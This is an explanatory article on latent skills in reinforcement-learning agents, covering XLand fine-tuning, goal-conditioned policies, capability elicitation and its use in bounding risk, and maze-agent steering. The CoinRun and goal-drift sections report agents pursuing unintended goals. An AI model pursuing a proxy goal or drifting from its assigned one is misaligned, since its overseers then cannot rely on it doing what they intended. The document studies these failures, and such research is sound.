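# Latent skills in generalist agents: what fine-tuning and new goals reveal that zero-shot tests miss

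## What an agent does at first and what it is able to do

A latent skill is an ability that an agent has gained from earlier training but that a given test does not reveal. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated room or a workshop with a robot arm, to achieve a goal. Latent skills matter most in generalist agents, each of which is trained on many different tasks. Such an agent sometimes fails a new task, then does it well after a little more training, a few more attempts or a different statement of the goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case at DeepMind, where about half an hour of further training could greatly raise an agent's score on a new task.

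When an agent's score improves after extra training, the agent may have had the skill all along, in which case the first score was too low, or the training may have taught it the skill, in which case the first score was accurate at the time. Behavior alone is often consistent with both explanations, so the main task is to find tests whose results would differ depending on which one is true.

### How an agent learns

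Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training agents by trial and error. At each training step, the agent receives an observation, such as its view of a simulated room, and chooses an action, such as turning left or picking up a cube. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, changes in response and returns a new observation and a single number, the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the reward to define the agent's goal, with a high number meaning that the agent is doing well.

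An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In modern agents the policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The network takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The agent has to find good actions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones, which is one reason training can take hundreds of millions of steps.

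Later rewards count as well as immediate ones. One attempt at a task, from start to finish, is an episode, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual way of adding up the rewards in it:

$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 and the same reward after 17 steps for 0.84, so a policy that reaches the reward sooner scores slightly higher.

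In an ordinary test, researchers freeze the weights, let the agent act and add up the reward. The reward then measures the attempt but no longer changes the policy.

### One network, many goals

A chess program trained only to win can't be asked to lose as fast as possible, because it has no input for a goal. Its goal was fixed in its weights by the reward it was trained on. A generalist agent receives its goal as an input, along with the observation. Murphy writes such a policy as $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ given the situation $s$ and the goal $g$. In the same room, the network should walk up to a purple sphere under one $g$ and hide from an opponent under another.

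That extra input, the goal specification, may be a logical formula, a reward function, a vector (a list of numbers) or a sentence. In XLand, the simulated world that Stooke and colleagues built, it is a formula that joins relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding" with "and" and "or". A network trained on formulas of one shape may do nothing sensible with a formula of another shape, even if the new goal is easy.

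Murphy also distinguishes agents that pursue many goals in one environment from agents that face many tasks, where the way the environment works may change too. A new goal in a familiar environment is an easier test than a new goal in a world where objects move differently, so failing it is more surprising.

A generalist agent's scores on its training tasks are a poor guide to its ability, because the network may have memorized solutions that work nowhere else. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) complained that much of the field still tested policies in exactly the environment used to train them, and that the resulting policies often failed when a level changed even slightly. Researchers can instead test an agent on held-out tasks, which they keep out of training for this purpose. In Procgen, a set of video games with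 program-generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels of a game and test on the full range of levels. Held-out tasks can also differ more from the training tasks, as when a robot trained in a simulator is tested on a real floor.

Zero-shot performance is how well an agent does the first time it attempts a held-out task, with no further training, practice or examples. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the phrase "without a fine-tuning or adaptation period". Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a particular task, usually for far less time than the original training.

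Under the zero-shot definition, an agent can still learn during the test even though its weights are frozen. Kirk and colleagues allow the policy to use the whole history of the episode so far, so it can adapt partway through an attempt. For example, an agent might wander for a minute before finding the exit, then head straight for it the next time it starts from the same corner.

### Competence and performance

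In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in actual situations. Performance doesn't fully reflect competence because of memory limits, distraction and slips. In his account, linguists can't observe competence directly and have to infer it from real speech, including false starts. Similarly, anyone who tests an agent has to infer what it is able to do from what it does.

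Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Firestone argues that before concluding from a failure that a machine lacks an ability, one should ask whether something superficial kept it from showing that ability. An image classifier that must pick from a fixed list of labels cannot answer "some grey and white stripes", even if its inner layers have detected them. This practice comes from developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists look for measures that do not depend on hands. If the failure persists after testers remove such obstacles, the case for a missing ability is stronger. Firestone also warns that a system can succeed without the competence the test was meant to detect,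 and grants that the theoretical standing of the distinction is still debated.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction between performance and competence to neural networks, and illustrates it with a bilingual person who mostly speaks one language and uses the other only when the occasion demands it. If that person worked as a waiter, they might give a blank look to a customer who says good evening in Portuguese, then take the order in Portuguese ten minutes later. The blank look was the waiter's performance, and on its own it gave the customer little evidence about the waiter's competence.

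The analogy with people is imperfect because fine-tuning changes some of the network's weights, so the network that passes the second test is, strictly speaking, a different network from the one that failed the first. A new goal leaves the weights unchanged. Success after a new goal is therefore more direct evidence about the original agent than success after fine-tuning, although a long, detailed goal can itself contain a good deal of instruction.

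### Elicitation and its budget

Elicitation is any deliberate attempt to bring out an ability an agent already has, using goals, examples, repeated tries, search or fine-tuning. The term is now common in work on language models, the systems behind chatbots. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, mentions carefully written prompts and access to outside tools among the methods, and says testers might underestimate a model without such methods. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) reports that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

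Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation used to judge risk as one that yields an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve. Zero-shot performance is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

Elicitation is defined by its aim, not its result, so someone who fine-tunes an agent to reveal a skill may instead teach the agent that skill. How likely this is depends on the elicitation budget, which limits the data, training steps, attempts or adjustable parameters that can be used. With an unlimited budget, elicitation is no different from training. When only a few dozen parameters in a large network can be changed, there is little room to add a complicated skill, though there may be enough to activate one the agent already has.

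Training budgets are easy to misjudge because the unit affects how large they seem. The half hour of computing in XLand was 100 million steps, while the standard Procgen procedure, as Kirk and colleagues give it, allows 25 million steps for the whole of training. The comparison is rough because steps in different environments are not equivalent, but 100 million steps is not obviously a small amount of training.

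The elicitation gap is the difference between an agent's zero-shot score and its score on the same task after elicitation. It is easy to confuse with the generalization gap in Kirk and colleagues' survey, which compares one agent's scores on training tasks and test tasks. An elicitation gap of zero can mean that the agent was already at its best, that it lacks the skill, or that the elicitation was poor.

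A large gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned scores is also ambiguous. The usual check is a from-scratch control, an untrained network that gets the same further training as the tested agent, to show how much that training teaches by itself. Suppose an agent scores 5 out of 100 zero-shot and 80 after fine-tuning. If the untrained network also reaches about 75, latent skill is not needed to explain the gain. If it stays at 2, the agent's earlier training contributed something that mattered, though the control does not show what.

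### Three explanations of a quick success

Perhaps the waiter grew up speaking Portuguese and did not expect to hear it at work. The equivalent in an agent is a complete skill that the test did not call for. The best evidence for such a skill is that the agent succeeds on its first attempt when only the goal specification has changed. If the agent needed fine-tuning, the signs would be that it needed very little, that its score jumped early instead of climbing gradually, and that the skill also appeared in related tasks it was not fine-tuned on. Researchers can sometimes look inside the network too. Park and colleagues call a capability hidden when systematic changes to a network's internal representations produce the right output but ordinary prompting does not.

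The waiter might instead speak Spanish and some French, and after a few minutes put together something the customer recognizes as Portuguese. In this case the agent already has the parts of the skill but has to combine them. Kirk and colleagues use the term systematicity for this kind of generalization, which recombines known parts and rules. For example, an agent that has mastered the basics of stacking blocks can then stack them in new arrangements. To support this explanation, researchers can test the parts one at a time. Suppose an agent can fetch a key, and can open a door with a key already in hand, but fails when it has to do both in order. If most failures occur between the two steps, and the agent improves quickly once it has found the right order by chance, missing parts are not the problem. A stronger test is to train a second agent on everything except doors and see whether the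 quick improvement disappears. This requires control over the original training, which outside testers seldom have.

The remaining possibility is that the agent lacked the skill and learned it during the test, like a waiter who knew no Portuguese but picked up enough in ten minutes to take an order. There is good evidence for this if a control trained from scratch improves about as fast as the agent, if the score rises gradually with further training, or if the gain is confined to the exact task the agent practiced. Some tasks require learning during the test because success depends on a fact that no earlier training could have supplied, such as which of four boxes holds the reward today.

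If a network trained from scratch fails to learn a task, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the fine-tuned agent already had the skill before fine-tuning. An untrained network moves more or less at random. If reward comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions, the network may never reach it and so have nothing to learn from. The pretrained agent can already walk, avoid walls and approach objects, so it sometimes reaches the reward and learns from there. It would easily beat the untrained network even if the skill were entirely new to it. A fairer comparison would be with a network that has had similar general training but no opportunity to acquire that skill.

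The explanations also overlap. An agent that takes a thousand attempts to discover that the key comes before the door has learned the order, but it has also used two abilities it already had. How much of its success is due to the earlier training depends on how long an agent with neither ability would have needed.

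## XLand: half an hour of fine-tuning on held-out tasks

Stooke and colleagues' 2021 fine-tuning experiment at DeepMind is a good first test of these explanations. Their agent had practiced on millions of tasks, so it could easily have picked up abilities that a first attempt would not show. They also trained a control agent from scratch. Interpreting the result depends on what the fine-tuned agent had practiced beforehand and what it had never had a reason to practice.

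### Worlds, goals and co-players

XLand is a simulated 3D space that runs on the Unity game engine. Every task combines a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. A generator builds the world by fitting together floor tiles and ramps at different heights, then scatters black, purple and yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over them. A nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts. Each player sees a small first-person image of the world and can walk, look around, carry objects and use one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started.

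The four relations in XLand's goal formulas combine with the objects, floors and players to give 212 basic statements, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". A goal can also require a statement to be false. Up to three statements joined by "and" make an option, and up to three options joined by "or" make a goal. The reward for goal $g$ when the simulation is in state $s$ is

$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$

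Here $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only when every statement in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is satisfied. If the goal is "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent", an agent that can see the opponent gets a reward of 1 at that step, whatever it is holding. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so the score on a task is the number of steps at which the goal was true. The agent sees neither the reward nor the other players' goals.

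This language limits which goals an agent can be given. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the network cannot take in a goal of the form "(A or B) and (C or D)". Rewriting the goal as a list of options would require four, "A and C", "A and D", "B and C" and "B and D", but the goals in XLand's test set have at most three. An agent might therefore have every ability such a goal requires but be unable to receive the goal.

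Co-players can change what a task requires. Suppose an agent and its co-player both have the goal of holding a purple or yellow sphere. If the co-player runs off with the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow. If the co-player tags the agent on sight, the agent may do better to hide or to tag first. During training, some co-players stood still, some moved at random, and others were agents from earlier rounds of training that pursued their own goals.

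### Five generations of training

Many randomly generated tasks are useless for training because they never give a reward or always do. Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn nothing until the reward varies, as the LessWrong essay explains. Stooke and colleagues therefore filtered the tasks. For each one, the agent played ten trial episodes and a random policy played ten more. The system kept the task only if the agent was not already doing very well, if it beat the random policy often enough, and if the random policy did badly.

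The thresholds for "very well" and "often enough" changed during training. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds. Sometimes the system replaced a weaker agent with a slightly altered copy of a stronger one. The tasks became harder as the agents improved.

The filter also rejected any task on which the agent scored nothing in all ten trial episodes, because the agent had not beaten the random policy even once. The agent therefore got no direct practice on tasks where it could not yet score.

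Stooke and colleagues trained five generations this way. From the second generation on, each agent spent its first four billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The first two generations learned from a modified reward, which the agent received for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. This pushed the agents to interact with objects instead of standing still. The last three generations learned from the ordinary reward. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation took 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

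### What the agent did zero-shot

On the held-out test set, the final agent scored at least one step of reward in 95% of tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and concluded that no human could have done them either. Nearly all required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which is generally impossible if the opponent does not cooperate. In one other task, a physics bug put the target object out of reach.

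Earning reward on a single step is a weak test, so they also compared the agent's scores with those of the best mixture of some previously trained agents. The median was 112% of that reference score, and the tenth percentile was 82%. The agent therefore did better than the reference agents on a typical task, but these figures don't measure how close it came to perfect play.

Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 levels by hand, including versions of capture the flag, hide and seek and king of the hill, and kept them all out of training. The agent averaged 585 out of 900 on these levels, or 65%. It never scored in six of them.

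The agent failed one level in which it had to lay an object across a chasm as a bridge to reach another object on the far side. It fell in and could not get out, though it managed a second level with a narrower gap. No world in training had a pit without an exit, so falling had only ever delayed the agent a little. It also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors, although it could sometimes build one. In one successful case it threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind admits that such behaviors "often appear to be accidental", though they occurred consistently.

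Three of the six failures involved moving another player. In the levels Make Follow Easy and Make Follow Hard, the agent had to lead a follower to a particular floor. In Sheep Herder, it had to make the other player stand near certain objects.

### The fine-tuning experiment

Stooke and colleagues then trained the finished agent for another 100 million steps on each of several of the hand-authored levels. They used no population of agents, no filter and no tuning of settings. At about 50,000 steps a second, the training took around 30 minutes per level. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch on each level for the same number of steps.

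Scores are percentages of 900, the maximum possible reward on a level. This is a loose upper bound, since even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects it wants. The networks trained from scratch averaged 9% (about 81 steps of reward), the original agent 39% zero-shot (about 351) and the fine-tuned agent 77% (about 693). Fine-tuning raised the score on every level tested, while the network trained from scratch got no reward in most cases.

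The 100 million fine-tuning steps are only about 0.05% of the 200 billion that an agent in the final generation had already taken, and the true share is smaller still because the 200 billion leaves out the four earlier generations. But the agent had spread its 200 billion steps over 3.4 million tasks, or about 59,000 steps (65 episodes) per task. Fine-tuning gave it about 111,000 episodes on a single level, some 1,700 times as much practice as it had on an average training task. At normal speed, those episodes would take five months of uninterrupted play, and we would not usually say that a person who needed that much practice at one small game had known how to play it all along.

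The two scores are also mismatched, because the zero-shot score comes from a level the agent had never seen and the fine-tuned score comes from the same level after the agent had trained on it. XLand's definition of a world fixes the starting positions of the players and objects, so the agent could have learned a route that works only there. Some of the rise from 39% to 77% may therefore come from practicing on the test level. Stooke and colleagues could have checked this by moving the objects or slightly changing the layout, then retesting the fine-tuned agent.

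The paper reports scores only from before and after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the improvement came early, as it might with a latent skill, or gradually.

### Doubling, or a gain of 340%?

Going from 39% to 77% is a gain of 97%, yet Stooke and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved the agent's performance by 340% on average. Both figures can be correct if the 340% is an average of the percentage gains on individual levels. Two invented tasks show how this could happen.

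| | Zero-shot score | Fine-tuned score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 70 | 520 | 643% |
| Task B | 630 | 860 | 37% |
| Average of the scores | 350 | 690 | 97% |
| Average of the two gains | | | 340% |

The average scores here are 39% and 77% of 900, the same as in the experiment. The 340% comes almost entirely from Task A, where the agent's starting score was so low that any decent final score is a huge percentage gain. If the agent had started at 35 instead of 70 on Task A, its gain would have been 1,386%, even though it would have been only slightly worse at the task to begin with.

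The paper does not show how the 340% was calculated, so this is only a plausible reconstruction. One problem with it is that the agent had never scored on Make Follow Easy, one of the levels used for fine-tuning. A percentage gain from zero is undefined, so the average must either leave that level out or treat it specially. The 340% could also be a mix-up of units, since the average score rose by about 342 steps of reward, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

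The average scores are the better guide to the size of the elicitation gap, which is 38% of the ceiling of 900. Fine-tuning closed about 62% of the distance between the zero-shot score and that ceiling, a large improvement that does not depend on how percentages are averaged.

### Make Follow Easy

The most striking change came in Make Follow Easy, a level where the agent had scored nothing before fine-tuning. The agent gets a reward whenever the other player is standing on a particular floor, and the other player's policy is to follow the agent. Stooke and colleagues attributed the zero-shot failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, believe or intend. The agent could not see the follower's goal, so in their view it would have had to experiment with the follower's behavior. It experimented only with objects, as in one puzzle where it rearranged three cubes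 for most of a minute until their positions satisfied the goal.

After 30 minutes of fine-tuning, the agent scored consistently on Make Follow Easy. The level probably doesn't require a theory of mind, because an agent that walks to the target floor and waits there will bring the follower with it, whether or not it represents the follower as wanting anything. Half an hour on a single level would also be a surprisingly short time to develop one.

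The training method makes this more plausible. The LessWrong essay explains that the algorithm that trained the agent has no part that directly predicts what other players will do. According to the essay, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, appeared to anticipate its opponents only because it had met many similar situations and learned which actions worked in them. Fine-tuning could have produced leading in the same way.

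It is also fairly clear why the agent did not lead the follower at first. It had little chance in training to find out that leading was possible. "The opponent is on this floor" was one of the statements in XLand's goal language, but with nearly every co-player in training, the agent could not have helped make it true by walking to that floor itself, because the co-player would have stood still or pursued its own goal. None of the 212 statements was about one player being near the other, so no co-player in training had following as its stated goal, although one with the goal of seeing its opponent might have followed it. The filter would also have rejected most tasks in which the agent couldn't influence where its opponent went.

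Running the original agent in Make Follow Easy, with its weights unchanged but its goal changed to "be on the target floor yourself", would help show whether the skill was complete before fine-tuning. The test is reasonable because the agent coped well with new goals, even in the middle of an episode. If the follower then stepped onto the floor, the original network already contained the whole sequence of movements, and the original goal had not triggered it. Stooke and colleagues report no such trial. I would expect the follower to succeed, but if it stood at the edge of the floor, it might be just outside it.

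Even if that trial had worked, the agent would still have lacked the connection between "get the opponent onto that floor" and "go there yourself". The best explanation is that the agent had the parts of the skill and fine-tuning joined them. It could already walk to a named floor. It probably got its first rewards by chance while wandering around the level with the follower behind it, and the algorithm then strengthened whatever the agent had been doing at the time.

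New learning remains a serious alternative explanation, because 111,000 episodes are more than enough to memorize one route. The Make Follow Hard task could have helped test this, since it is the same task with a higher and smaller target floor. An agent that had learned to lead a follower should improve there without further training, and perhaps in Sheep Herder too, while one that had memorized a path through a single level should not. Stooke and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned agent did on either task.

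### What the from-scratch control rules out

The networks that started untrained averaged 9% after the same 100 million steps, so half an hour of training cannot by itself account for the fine-tuned scores. Something in the agent's earlier training made a large difference. This is the firmest conclusion the experiment supports, and it holds whether the agent already had the skills or only learned them quickly.

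DeepMind's announcement says that agents trained from scratch "cannot learn these tasks at all", but the paper says only that they failed on most of the tasks within the same budget. These agents averaged about 81 steps of reward overall despite getting none on most levels. They must therefore have averaged more than 162 on the others, so they learned a fair amount on some levels in half an hour.

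The untrained networks also had the usual handicap of starting with random movements, here with 2,100 possible combinations of actions at every step. Stooke and colleagues showed how large that handicap is in another experiment, where they trained new agents on XLand's whole range of tasks. An agent trained with both the filter and the modified reward got some reward in 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps, while one trained with neither learned no meaningful policy. The from-scratch networks in the fine-tuning experiment had 100 million steps and a plain setup. Practicing a single level is a different problem from learning thousands, but these networks were still a very weak control.

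Longer training from scratch would have made the comparison more informative. If an untrained network had caught up with the fine-tuned agent after a billion steps, the earlier training would have been equivalent to about 900 million steps of practice on that level. If it had still scored nothing after 50 billion steps, the likely reason would be that it had never reached a reward.

XLand would also allow the fairer comparison, with an agent that has general training but lacks the skill in question. For Make Follow Easy, researchers could train an agent in XLand with every statement about the opponent removed from its goals, then fine-tune it for the same half hour. If it did as well as the original agent, general competence would be enough to explain the success. The training would be slow, since 200 billion steps take about 46 days at the speed that Stooke and colleagues report. They already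 had a substitute that would have taken less time, their second-generation agent, which earned some reward in 91% of test tasks but had a tenth-percentile score of only 23%. Fine-tuning that agent would have shown how much the later, more refined training contributed.

Freezing some of the weights would help to locate the change. In the XLand agent, one part of the network processes what the agent has seen so far without information about the goal, and a separate part brings in the goal afterwards. Researchers could freeze the first part and fine-tune only the second. If this raised the score on Make Follow Easy as much as full fine-tuning did, the agent's perception and memory would already have been good enough, and fine-tuning would mainly have changed how it responded to the goal. DeepMind later froze all the weights of an agent called AdA and allowed it repeated attempts, so weight changes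 could not explain any improvement between attempts. Language model researchers have since developed more direct ways to distinguish revealing a skill from teaching it.

Stooke and colleagues do not explain how they chose the levels for fine-tuning, and a random draw from the 42 would have been easier to interpret. The original agent averaged 39% on the chosen levels and 65% on the full set, so the chosen levels were harder than usual for it. Choosing hard levels is a sensible way to test whether fine-tuning can rescue a failing agent, but it exaggerates how far zero-shot tests underrate the agent in general. The reported rise of 38 points would be impossible across all 42 levels, where the average could rise by at most 35 points before reaching the maximum score of 900.

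## Changing the goal: XLand agents and maze agents

Giving an agent a new goal, unlike fine-tuning it, doesn't change its weights. Suppose an agent can carry spheres up ramps, but the goal in every test is to stand on the purple floor. The agent walks there without touching a sphere, so the testers don't learn whether it can carry one. If they then change the goal to getting the yellow sphere to an upper floor, and the agent carries it there on the first attempt, the network almost certainly had the skill already.

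An agent trained on one fixed reward has no goal input to change. Researchers can still try to redirect it by moving its target or editing its internal activity, but a failure is then harder to interpret.

### How the XLand network uses its goal

Stooke and colleagues designed the XLand agent's network to do the following at every step:

1. A recurrent core, the part of the network that carries memory forward, combines the current image with what it has stored so far. It does not receive the goal.
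2. A predictor estimates which of the relations in the goal are true at the moment, such as whether the purple sphere is near the opponent.
3. An attention mechanism uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of the memory. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each of the options joined by "or".
4. For each of these results, the network estimates a value, the future reward it expects from pursuing that option until the end of the episode.
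5. If an option has a higher value than the whole goal, the network chooses its action using the result for that option.

The last step relies on a simple fact about goals with alternatives. If $V^*(g)$ is the most reward that any policy can expect from goal $g$, and $g_1, \dots, g_k$ are its options, then

$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(g_i)$

A policy that satisfies one option also satisfies the whole goal, so the whole goal is worth at least as much as its best option. Training therefore pushed the network's estimate for the whole goal towards its estimate for the best option, and the finished agent's estimates obeyed this rule about 90% of the time. In a comparison of agents trained for 20 billion steps, replacing this design with a simpler one lowered performance by roughly 30%.

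In one episode, the agent had a goal with three options and could see a black pyramid and an orange floor. At first it assigned the highest value to putting the pyramid on the floor. When a yellow sphere came into view after about 2.5 seconds, the value of another option, getting the pyramid near a yellow sphere, rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead. A test of whether the agent could put pyramids on orange floors would have counted this episode as a failure.

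### A new goal partway through an episode

In training, the agent's goal never changed during an episode. To test whether it could cope with a change, Stooke and colleagues took 500 tasks from the held-out test set, each with a single-relation goal and stationary co-players. They extended the episodes from 900 to 1,350 steps. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, and its reward in that period did not count. They then replaced the goal and counted the reward over the remaining 900 steps.

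For comparison, the researchers ran the same games but cleared the agent's memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode were starting. The agent scored almost the same either way, so its memory of pursuing the first goal did not interfere with pursuing the second. The network's design probably helped, since its memory never received the old goal.

The memory did not help either, which is a little surprising because the agent had spent a minute in the room by then and could have remembered where things were. Perhaps it retained little of the layout, or perhaps the tasks were too easy for memory to matter.

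The experiment shows that one set of weights holds many simple skills and that the goal determines which one appears. But the agent did just as well when it started over with the new goal, so a zero-shot test with that goal would have revealed the same skills. The skills were latent only in tests that used a different goal.

Switching goals is harder when the agent has to notice the change itself. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a test in which language-model agents were told to minimize emissions until a threshold had passed, then to maximize profit. Most models often strayed from the current goal, both before and after the switch. Yet the models newer than GPT-4o-mini consistently identified the new goal, so recognizing a goal is evidently not enough to make an agent stick to it.

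Another useful check is whether an agent uses its goal input at all. One way is to corrupt the input and see whether the behavior changes. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test on a simulated wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze. Given a direction to follow, the robot reached its goal 45.8% of the time. With the direction reversed and the weights unchanged, it succeeded 0.2% of the time. In a second task, a robot had to push a puck to a target. Reversing the direction cut its success from 35.9% to 2.9%, but the robot still often touched the puck. If corrupting the goal had made no difference, failure on a new goal would have been poor evidence that the robot lacked the skill.

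### Hide and seek without practice

In XLand's version of hide and seek, one player gets a reward for seeing the other, and the other gets a reward for staying out of sight. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 snapshots of the agent during its final generation and played each possible pairing, including each snapshot against itself, in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking, although the agent had never trained on the game or against any of the snapshots.

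The style of play also changed between generations. As the hider, the fourth-generation agent moved erratically, while the fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker, often going up a ramp to the far side of a platform so that the seeker had to go around. As the seeker, the fourth-generation agent stopped once it saw its opponent and often lost sight of it, while the fifth-generation agent stayed close behind.

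In training, the agent sometimes had the goal of seeing another player who was busy with a different goal, so it had practiced finding and following players, but not players who were trying to hide. Hide and seek combined abilities that had improved in other games, and the agent's training scores would not have shown how good it was becoming at this one.

### The CoinRun agent and the moved coin

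In CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

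In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, it would instead die or get stuck. The reward can be zero in both cases, so the score alone does not distinguish them.

During training, getting the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right had all led to the same reward. To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

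The agent's success rate can overstate how much it seeks the coin, because the coin is often on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

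When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents were much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. These results leave open whether the original agent already had the skill, because these agents were trained separately, with varied levels throughout, and 2% of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels.

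Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how the wrong goal can survive training when few levels distinguish it from the intended goal. Suppose the total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behavior in a fraction $\alpha$ of levels. A policy that always follows the wrong goal then loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can produce such a policy. This proves only that the wrong goal can survive, so it doesn't conflict with the large effect that 2% of levels had in CoinRun.

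They propose training on the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible. For an agent that ignores its target, those are the levels where the target has moved. In their grid worlds, this made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, though some still learned the wrong one.

Whether the original CoinRun agent had a latent ability to collect coins depends partly on whether it could recognize them. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If the same was true of the original agent, its low score understated its skill at running and dodging but fairly measured its ability to seek coins. It may not have been good at running left either, since it had little reason to practice that.

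Agents without a goal input can have fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to reach another. They then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. For each agent, they gave every object $A$ a score $s_A$ and modeled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the other pairs.

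The second round of training did not erase the preferences from the first. This complicates fine-tuning as a test of skill, since an agent may do badly on its new task because it still prefers an old target. The preferences are also hard to predict from the training reward. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than color, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

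### Redirecting the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence of a latent skill, in a maze agent. Langosco's group had trained 15 networks to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese for network $n$ was always somewhere in the top-right $n \times n$ squares. The first two networks, trained with almost no variety in the cheese's position, did not pursue it when it was well away from the corner. Mini and colleagues concentrated on the fifth network.

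In about 5,000 mazes where that network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It did so more often when the cheese was close to that corner or to the point where the routes divided. A tester who happened to use mazes where the cheese was far from both could easily have concluded that the agent couldn't seek it.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a $16 \times 16$ grid of numbers that serves as a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activity followed the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same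 place.

They then set a single number in one of these channels to a large positive value, leaving the other 32,767 numbers at that stage of the network unchanged. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. No weights had changed, so the agent must already have been able to find its way to those places.

To measure this effect, they removed the real cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take each step of the shortest path to a chosen square. If the path has $t$ steps, with action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, the score is

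$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$

This is a kind of average probability per step. In $13 \times 13$ mazes it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are not success rates. At 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target squares worked better than any of the edits, so at least part of the shortfall was due to the edits rather than to the agent being bad at reaching those squares. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

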